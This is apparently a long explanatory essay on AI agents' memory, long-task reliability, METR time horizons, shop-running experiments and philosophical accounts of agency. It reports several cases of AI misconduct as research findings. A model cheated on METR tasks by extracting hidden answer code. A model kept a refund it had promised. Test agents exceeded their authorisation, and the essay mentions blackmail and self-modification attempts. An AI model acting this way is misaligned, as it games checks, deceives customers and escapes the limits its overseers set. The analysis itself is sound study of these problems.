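LoCoMo's conversations average about 26,000 tokens, so Astra could read roughly 40 at once without notes. LongMemEval, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is more demanding. Its 500 questions concern chat histories of about 115,000 tokens in one version and 1.5 million in another. Some test whether a system uses the latest version of a fact that has changed, which is close to the accountant's problem. At the time, commercial assistants and long-context models lost about 30% of their accuracy when recalling information across many sessions. Those systems are now two years old, so the figure is of little use for judging current ones.

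Both benchmarks consist mainly of questions about the past. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes running the same agent twice, once with its accumulated memory and once with the memory reset, and comparing how well it does new work. If both runs do equally well, the agent has a record of its experience but hasn't learned anything useful from it.

The paper separates four stages of memory to find out where it fails. For the April rule, a tester would check whether the note still exists, whether the harness finds it, whether the model uses it, and whether the chart comes out right. Even if each stage works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all four work only 81% of the time. About one chart in five would then have the wrong months, an error rate that an employer would not accept from a person for long.

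### What companies offer in late 2026

Current products store memory mostly as text outside the model. ChatGPT and Claude can save facts about a user or search earlier conversations. Coding agents read files of standing instructions, and some, like Astra in Codex, keep their own notes. Anthropic's agents still ran on fixed weights in February 2026, when Amodei said the company was working on continual learning.

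There are good commercial reasons for this. When all customers use the same weights, a company can process many requests together on the same chips. A private copy of a model with 27 billion weights would take up 54 gigabytes per customer at the usual precision, or 54 petabytes for a million customers. Small additions such as LoRA take up far less space, but the company would still have to test whether each one had damaged the model. Deleting one fact from trained weights is also much harder than deleting a line from a file.

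Notes stored as text also remain usable when the model is replaced. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced its predecessor after eleven weeks, and weight changes made for the old model would generally not have worked in the new one, but either model can use the accountant's note about April.

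## Can they keep working towards one end for days?

To close a company's books, an agent would have to take hundreds of steps, notice when one went wrong, and still be working on the right accounts several days later. Yann LeCun thinks language models are badly suited to long tasks because their errors accumulate.

### Errors that accumulate

Suppose a model makes an error with probability e at each step, and a single error ruins the result. Its chance of getting through n steps is then

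(1 − e)ⁿ

A model with a 1% chance of error at each step gets through 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and through 500 steps less than 1% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits this argument to LeCun and applies it to tokens, 500 of which fill only about a page. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's actions.

The formula assumes that the agent never fixes its errors. If the agent fixes nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of success is much higher.

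| | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps go wrong, no repairs | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% of steps go wrong, nine in ten repaired | 90% | 61% |

Programming agents can fix many of their errors because a failed test or an error message reveals them. An agent that books an invoice to the wrong customer may get no signal until the customer complains.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* also rejects the assumption that every token is equally risky. It argues that a long text's coherence depends on a few key tokens, and cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. If only those tokens could spoil a 500-token answer, there would be 45 chances to fail instead of 500, and a 1% error rate per token would give a success rate of 64%. That estimate is generous, because a wrong digit can ruin a calculation even if it doesn't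 depend on distant context. But models do write long, coherent texts, which they couldn't do if 1% of their tokens ruined the text.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because one error may lead to others. During pretraining, a model continues only text from its training data, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) compares this to imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert. A self-driving car trained only on recordings of good drivers has no examples of how to recover after drifting onto the verge. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length, because a journey twice as long has twice as many chances for a first mistake and twice as much remaining distance in which more mistakes can follow.

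*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) has a simple formula for this effect. If each step fails with probability q when everything before it is correct, and each earlier error adds c to the failure probability of every later step, then the probability of failure at step t is roughly

q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

With q at 0.1% and c at one percentage point, the failure rate is 0.27% at step 100 and about 14% at step 500. The agent would make about 14 errors in a 500-step run, compared with one error every two runs without the effect. The paper didn't fit these parameters to data, so the numbers only illustrate how quickly the failure rate could rise after a few uncorrected mistakes.

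Reinforcement learning should help models keep working towards one end for days, because they train on their own attempts, including those in which they made a mistake and recovered. How much it helps has to be measured.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began measuring task length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half of the time.

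1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228.
2. Skilled professionals do the tasks as quickly as they can, and METR averages their successful times. If it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate.
3. An agent makes six attempts at each task, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look through suspicious attempts for cheating.
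4. METR fits a curve of success against human working time and finds the point where it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of two hours and k = 1, the model would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Companies often advertise running times instead. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* repeats Anthropic's claim from late 2025 that Claude could work on a Slack-style app for more than 30 hours with nobody stepping in. A slow agent can run that long on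 an easy task, so the two kinds of figure aren't comparable. METR also counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could share them out.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
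| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger suite. They may be somewhat high, because in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The horizon doubled about every seven months when measured from 2019, and every 89 days when measured from 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. If that is right, part of the growth comes from adapting to mistakes, which LeCun's formula leaves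 out.

The newest values are also the least certain. METR has timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally, because the model had nearly exhausted the benchmark. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes her colleague David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks were as long as Mythos Preview's estimated horizon when METR tested it. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

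Cheating made the problem worse in June. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of these estimates robust. Counting the attempts as failures seems right for users who want to hand over a task, since someone who asks for a working program has no use for a way around the tests. But the result then depends partly on whether the model follows rules, as well as on what it can do.

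Two outside reanalyses help show which of METR's results are reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons and their doubling time with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that early progress was less impressive than it looked on the chart, and progress since then has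 been more impressive.

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced the chart with an update that includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review.

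### The gap between 50% and 80%

Nobody would employ an accountant who gets half of the accounts wrong, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. If LeCun's formula held, with one constant error rate for all tasks, the 50% horizon would determine the 80% horizon. Success would halve with every additional h of working time, so that

P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

A model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. If its 50% horizon is 100 minutes, its 80% horizon should be 32 minutes.

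METR measured much lower ratios for several models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's from August 2025, which tdo (2025) listed in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The Opus 4.5 figures also come from the older suite, so they differ from the values in the table above.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | h | 0.32 h | 0.32 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
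| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

METR's curve gives Opus 4.5 a 50% chance of success on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% chance on 27-minute tasks. If its error rate were constant, the first figure would imply a 94% chance on 27-minute tasks and a 10% chance on 16-hour tasks. A curve through the two measured points gives about 33% at 16 hours. By this estimate, Opus 4.5 does worse on short tasks than a constant error rate implies but better on long ones, so its errors do not accumulate with task length as fast as LeCun's argument predicts.

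The likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how well they suit the model. Suppose the model has a 50% horizon of 20 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant error rate in each half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon would be just under 2 hours and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.18, the same as METR measured for GPT-5. METR's results for individual tasks also fit this explanation. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

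More attempts or more careful checking would help with the third of tasks that had mixed results, but not with those the model always fails. The model lacks some skill those tasks require, and a longer run would not supply it.

Opus 4.5's low ratio may be partly noise, because the intervals are wide. METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, so that model's ratio is at most 0.25.

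### Outside the test suite

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. A program scores them, and the human completion times come from people who are more like new contractors than employees who know the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the tasks are so unrealistic that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. No task involves other agents, and mistakes have serious consequences in very few of them. The second difference affects how errors accumulate, because an agent that can undo a bad edit is much more likely to finish than one that has already sent the wrong invoice.

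Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that need two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that need four to eight. The type of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

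In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what models can do. He puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting in the models' favour for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He calculates that METR-style estimates for current models are 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI.

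Naam is right that the gap is large, but part of it comes from the unit of measurement. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code may need 20 minutes for a change that would take METR's outside contractor half a day. Naam acknowledges this effect and cites an estimate of up to tenfold. His figure of 33 also rests on an extrapolation from a general capability index, because METR had no reliable measurement of the newest models. Compared with the 4 hours for Mythos Preview, the gap is a factor of 15. Even a tenfold contractor effect would not explain all of that, and the differences Witkin lists may explain the rest.

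METR has also tried to measure how long an agent is worth running. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spend roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% of extra speed, mostly on ideas that fail. Six models each received up to $10,000 for a run and started from a highly optimised record.

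The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best agent was worth paying for only up to the cost of about 22 hours of a person's work, or nearly three working days. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. The agents also started from the 78th record in a contest, which is unusually hard to improve on.

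### Running a shop

A business has no final test to pass, and a bad decision in the first week can still cost money in the tenth. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's site. It has to find suppliers by email, order drinks and snacks, set prices and have the machine restocked. None of these tasks is difficult, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens. Backlund and Petersson set the goal of ending with as much money as possible, and nobody intervened during a run.

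Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Yet its worst run ended at $476, without a single sale. The model had assumed that an order had arrived before it had, and the attempt to restock failed. A person would have checked the delivery again the next morning, but the model decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow. When the daily fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime.

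Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between the breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, so loss of memory doesn't seem to have caused them. The model had the facts it needed to recover but built on its own wrong conclusion instead, much as the theory of exposure bias predicts.

Later models rarely break down like this. The second version of the benchmark simulates a full year, and Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 ended it with about $8,000 on average, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with about $5,500. Opus 4.6 had been told to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance. It pursued that goal throughout the simulated year, but it took the instruction so literally that few owners would have approved. It promised a customer a refund and then kept the money.

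In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the experiment into the real world. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic set it the goal of making a profit, and people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The customers were employees who enjoyed testing Claude's limits. They talked it into discounts and got it to order tungsten cubes, which it sold at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claude did not accept. Around 1 April, it also promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

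In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models and better tools. The shop now had few weeks in which it lost money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less, because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. The agents were also still easy to talk into mistakes. They were ready to sign a contract for the future delivery of onions at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that American law has forbidden this kind of trade since 1958.

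The second phase is more encouraging about agents' persistence than about their judgement. A checklist in the harness can keep an agent from forgetting to look up a price, but it only covers problems that someone has anticipated, and no one had anticipated the one with onions.

### A port and two research papers

Software offers much better conditions. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how AI agents helped move Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript, to another programming language in 11 days. Sumner chose the goal, and a port is about as well defined as a large project can be. The old program shows what the new one should do in every situation, so agents can compare the two and fix the differences. They can also divide the code among themselves. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can contribute to a project of that size when errors are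 easy to detect. It doesn't show that a single agent has an 11-day time horizon, or how well one would do if it first had to decide which program was worth writing.

Research is closer to that second kind of problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

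The agents completed the long chain of technical steps that should have defeated them according to LeCun's formula, but they didn't produce research that specialists would accept. Two projects are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to please with another answer to it. But METR saw the same weakness on a different task in its November update, when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

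## Do they have goals of their own?

The coding agent that repaired the averaging function pursued a goal, but a programmer had set it. Once the tests passed, the harness ended the loop, and the agent didn't look for other bugs. Critics often say that such systems lack agency, which can mean at least four different things.

| What "lacks agency" can mean | The coding agent | What would change it |
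|---|---|---|
| It does not act unprompted | It starts when the programmer sends a request | A harness that starts the model on a timer or whenever a test fails |
| It does not keep goals between sessions | A new session contains no trace of the request unless the harness saved one | Notes that the harness loads every time |
| It does not originate its goals | The programmer chose the goal, and the agent chose steps towards it, such as reading the error message | Disputed |
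| It has no stake in the outcome | Nothing happens to the model if the test keeps failing | Disputed |

Ordinary software can start an agent without a request and reload its goals, and OpenAI already runs Astra in always-on agents. Acting unprompted is not much of an achievement, since even an alarm clock goes off without a request at the time.

It is harder to say what makes a goal the agent's own. An accountant closes the books because her employer wants them closed, and she is clearly an agent. But she took the job for her own reasons, may refuse to falsify a figure, and has something to lose if she does the work badly. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of these facts matter. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a spectrum of views, from those that rely on behaviour to those that require the biological organisation of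 a living thing.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is one of the more permissive views of having goals. On this view, a system has goals if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) adopts a similar condition, under which an AI system is an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals.

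The coding agent easily meets this condition. If we assume it is trying to make the test pass, we can predict that it will read the error message, open the file, edit it and run the tests again. We couldn't work that out by looking at its billions of weights. The same assumption would also give the right prediction if the mistake were in a different file.

The intentional stance works less well when behaviour depends on things unrelated to the goal. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* points out that language models may adapt for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt. If the agent gave up on the repair because someone had renamed a variable, "it is trying to make the test pass" would be a poor description. On this view, a model has more agency as its behaviour becomes more robust. But the stance works equally well for goals that the programmer assigned and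 goals that came from somewhere else, so we can't use it to determine whose goals they are.

### Changing the effects of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. Good results alone therefore don't make something an agent. In the paper's example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as a plug made for the purpose, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

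Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. Ice on the floor sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. Under certain assumptions, an algorithm can use many such experiments to work out which events are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

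The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change, for example over repeated trials. This is why Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent. Its weights are frozen, so it carries on as before when its actions start to have different effects. They do count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They treat thermostats the same way. A thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler.

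This verdict suits a program that plays one video game better than it suits the coding agent. Suppose the tool for running tests starts checking an old copy of the file unless the agent saves its work first. An agent that reads about this in the tool's description, or sees the same error after a correct edit, can save the file and try again. It can do this without any change to its weights because the new information is in its context window. The coding agent therefore passes the test only for changes that show up in its context and that in-context learning can handle.

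The same method can help identify an agent's goal. Suppose the programmer asks for a function that returns 0 for an empty list, but the test mistakenly requires 1. An agent that aims to pass the test will return 1, while one that aims to do what the programmer asked will return 0 and report the faulty test. In ordinary work the two goals lead to the same edits, so an observer can't tell them apart without changing the situation. Even then, the experiment shows only what the goal is, not how the agent came to have it.

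### What reinforcement learning adds

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike those trained by supervised learning. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs for particular inputs. But supervised learning, which would include pretraining on text, only improves the output for each input separately. Reinforcement learning also takes into account how an output affects later inputs, and so how well the system does over a whole episode.

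The coding agent gets no direct reward for running the tests. Training reinforces the habit because the error message makes a correct edit more likely a few steps later. A model straight out of pretraining might also produce a command to run the tests, but only because programmers often do so in the text it learned from.

Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may be able to act for reasons. A coding agent does something similar in words when it writes out how two possible edits would handle an empty list and then picks one. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats this ability to model the outcomes of different actions as the essential property of agency, in machines as well as in animals.

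A criterion based on training can classify two systems differently even when they behave alike, because their histories differ. A developer can train a second model to imitate the transcripts of an agent trained with reinforcement learning. The copy may make almost exactly the same edits, yet on a strict reading of Butlin's criterion only the original is an agent. One could reply that the copied habits exist because they once worked, but they worked for another system. It seems odd not to call the copy an agent when it would respond to a failed test in the same way as the original.

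Training by reward also doesn't guarantee that the reward becomes the system's goal, as *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* notes. Writing correct code, passing the tests and producing whatever the grader accepts will earn nearly the same rewards during training. A model could end up pursuing any of them, and we could only tell which when they conflict. A model can therefore acquire by accident a goal that nobody gave it, but this is different from choosing one.

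### The case for a living agent

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a much stricter standard for agency, with three conditions that an agent has to meet. Their approach is enactive, meaning it explains the mind through a living body's activity in its surroundings.

- **Individuality:** it produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its environment.
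- **Normativity:** its own way of staying in existence determines what is good or bad for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its dealings with the environment, and it regulates them according to those norms.

A bacterium has goals of its own in this sense. Its metabolism keeps producing the membrane and chemicals it is made of, which makes sugar good for it and some other substances poisonous. When it swims towards more sugar, it is acting on norms that come from its own makeup. A hospital patient also benefits when a nurse turns her over in bed, but the nurse is acting, not the patient.

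Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They conclude that a language model fails on individuality because people build and maintain it, fails on normativity because it generates no norms or goals, and partly fails on asymmetry because prompts drive what it does. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. They suggest calling it "a library-that-talks" instead of an agent.

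The coding agent comes a little closer than a chatbot to having goals of its own. It can work for hours on one request, and its edits change the files it will read next, so it is more plausibly the source of what happens. But it still has no norms of its own in this sense. The division by zero is bad for the people who use the program, but leaving it unfixed doesn't affect the agent's weights, servers or electricity supply.

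Barandiaran and Almendros leave room for these conditions to apply beyond biological life, because they think a person's habits also form a network that sustains itself. People act out of habit, each action strengthens or alters the habits behind it, and the resulting identity brings norms that go beyond survival, such as wanting to write a good philosophy paper. This doesn't obviously require a metabolism, but it does require that a system's actions change the system. Continual learning would therefore matter to whether an agent has goals of its own, even if it didn't make the agent more useful. A model with fixed weights can't form habits by acting, although the notes in its harness can change.

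The claim that a system must maintain itself to have goals is less convincing. A woman in intensive care who depends on nurses and a ventilator to stay alive can still want to change her will. Her goals may have developed while her body could maintain itself, but even if goals arise that way in animals, it would take a further argument to show that they can't arise any other way.

### Where the agent ends

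These accounts often give different answers because they are about different systems. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system's agency has to be measured relative to a frame of reference, and builds its case on the properties that Barandiaran's group considers essential. For the coding agent, someone has to decide whether the system is just the weights, the weights and the harness, or both plus the training process.

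The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the weights and the harness together as the agent, because in its account a model becomes autonomous only when combined with a persistent harness.

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, think this is what is wrong with current agents. They call a system agentic if its competence lies in workflows that engineers built around it, and agentive if its capabilities arise within the system itself. In their view, only agentive systems have genuine agency. They compare systems on five dimensions and propose an architecture, Goal-Identity-Configurator (GIC), in which all five would arise within the system.

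| | The coding agent | GIC |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A request in the context window | A hierarchy of goals that the system breaks down itself |
| Identity | Standing instructions that the harness loads | An identity that evolves |
| Decision-making | Written reasoning followed by a tool call | Simulation of possible actions in a separately trained world model |
| Self-regulation | Effort levels and limits that people set | A configurator that learns to regulate the system |
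| Learning | Notes, with fixed weights | Updates to the weights from real and simulated experience |

A GIC agent that received the request about the averaging function might first simulate several edits in its world model, and its configurator would determine how much simulation the problem needs. After the repair, it would train on what had happened. Xing and colleagues, quoted in Downes (2026), explain that the agent would also train on hypothetical sequences of events that it generates with its world model. For instance, it could practise on lists with missing values without touching a real program.

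Sutton wants a similar agent. Either one would have to overcome catastrophic forgetting, since its weights would keep changing while it worked.

The distinction between agentic and agentive systems is also less sharp than the terms suggest. In 2023 developers had to prompt models to make a plan and check their own work. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that reasoning models now often have both abilities built in. So reinforcement learning has already moved some functions from the harness into the weights, without a new architecture. Deng, who posted the paper on the website Hugging Face, wrote there that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves". Ordinary transformers may be starting to do this.

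Xing and colleagues make a better argument when they say that engineered workflows suit prescribed tasks but not the open world. For example, Anthropic's shop agents were ready to sign an onion contract, and a system that regulated itself might have checked whether it was legal first. If the argument is right, an agentive system should do better than an agentic one in situations its designers didn't foresee. Researchers could test this once someone has built an agentive system.

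Moving goals inside the system wouldn't fully settle who originates them, because a hierarchy of goals still has a goal at the top. *The Tao of Agency* (Sarkar, 2026) discusses autotelic systems, which generate their own goals. One way to build them is with intrinsic motivation, such as a reward for exploring situations the system predicts badly. Such an agent could set itself goals that its developer never thought of, but the developer still wrote the reward for exploring.

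People are in a similar position, since nobody chose to get hungry or to care what others think. Nobody would have goals of their own if such goals had to have no outside source, so a more sensible standard is whether a system can examine its goals and revise them for reasons. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes intentional agency, which it relates to planning, memory and learning, from reflective agency, which it relates to introspection and awareness of one's situation. Current models can write a critique of a goal, but whether the critique changes what they pursue beyond the present session depends mostly on the harness.

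### Measuring how hard a model tries

It is easier to measure how strongly a model pursues a goal than to establish whose goal it is. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that it isn't using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing each relevant ability on its own. From these tests they calculate how well the model would do if it applied its abilities fully, and compare that with what it actually does:

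goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so two blocks chosen at random come to 15 cm on average. If a model could reach 17 cm by fully using its abilities but only reaches 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 of a possible 2 cm over that average and scores 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

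In a harder task, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height without being told how high the blocks were. They had to measure the blocks, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. That is about 1 cm for the tallest blocks, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to a quarter of that. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of its five blocks once. It got 10.17 cm for one and 10.29 cm for another, a difference far too small to show which was taller. Its reading of 11.32 cm for a third was higher than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without taking any.

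Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Longer text in the context window did not explain the decline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest but still appeared to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. They did very well on a task in which one action in five went wrong at random and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupted the work, so they were not simply easy to distract.

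Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly better towers when the instructions told it to "really go for it", though they stayed well below what it was capable of. It built worse towers when told that its answer didn't matter.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property. But every task involved stacking blocks. The experiment also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions, and it used no harness. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how hard a system such as Astra would try.

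A low score may also mean that a model is pursuing a different goal, one it acquired in training. Everitt and colleagues measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring too soon may be pursuing one of these goals, which the user didn't give it.

Researchers can investigate what goal a model is pursuing by testing its behaviour and examining its internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does both for an agent navigating a grid. The researchers compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones, then altered the grid and added further goals to see whether the behaviour persisted. They also trained probes to read information from the network's internal vectors, as other researchers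 had done with Othello.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested an agent that ran on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The agent generally moved towards its goal, and its internal vectors contained a coarse map of the grid and plans for the next few moves. But objects that looked like goals and had no function could mislead it. The plans are good evidence that "goal-directed" was more than a convenient description of the agent's behaviour. The distractions suggest that the agent was partly following the appearance of a goal, which usually indicates a real one.

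### When agents exceed their instructions

In 2026, AI companies worried about agents doing too much rather than too little. Test agents went beyond what they were authorised to do, and METR published an independent investigation of one such case in August.

An agent can do something nobody asked for without having goals of its own. It may break rules because it is pursuing an assigned goal too hard, as Claude Opus 4.6 probably did when it kept a refund in the vending simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests may have a similar explanation. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent often has to be less than fully goal-directed to behave ethically, since it is good to make money but not by fraud.

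Readers of the philosophy blog Daily Nous argued about similar cases in the comments on its post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). One asked whether models showed real agency in experiments where they had apparently tried to blackmail users or change their own programming. Another replied that the models had only produced the kind of text found in their training data and hadn't injected code into the computers they ran on. That reply is reasonable for a chatbot that claims to be in love or enslaved, but it poorly describes an agent with tools, whose output can change files and send commands to other machines.

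An agent that exceeds its authorised scope could be pursuing the assigned task, a general habit of seeking high scores learned in training, or an independent aim such as access to more computers. To tell these apart, researchers could run an experiment based on Kenton's test, changing the setup so that exceeding the scope no longer helps with the task and seeing whether the agent stops. If it continues only when doing so raises its score, the likely cause is a habit from training. An independent aim should show up across unrelated tasks, even when pursuing it lowers the score.

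If an agent breaks into a computer once, and the break-in would help with its task, all three explanations fit. The first two need fewer assumptions, because reinforcement learning directly rewards finding ways to succeed. Which explanation is correct may matter little to the computer's owner, but it affects whether clearer instructions or different rewards would prevent the next break-in.

### Whether intelligence needs autonomy

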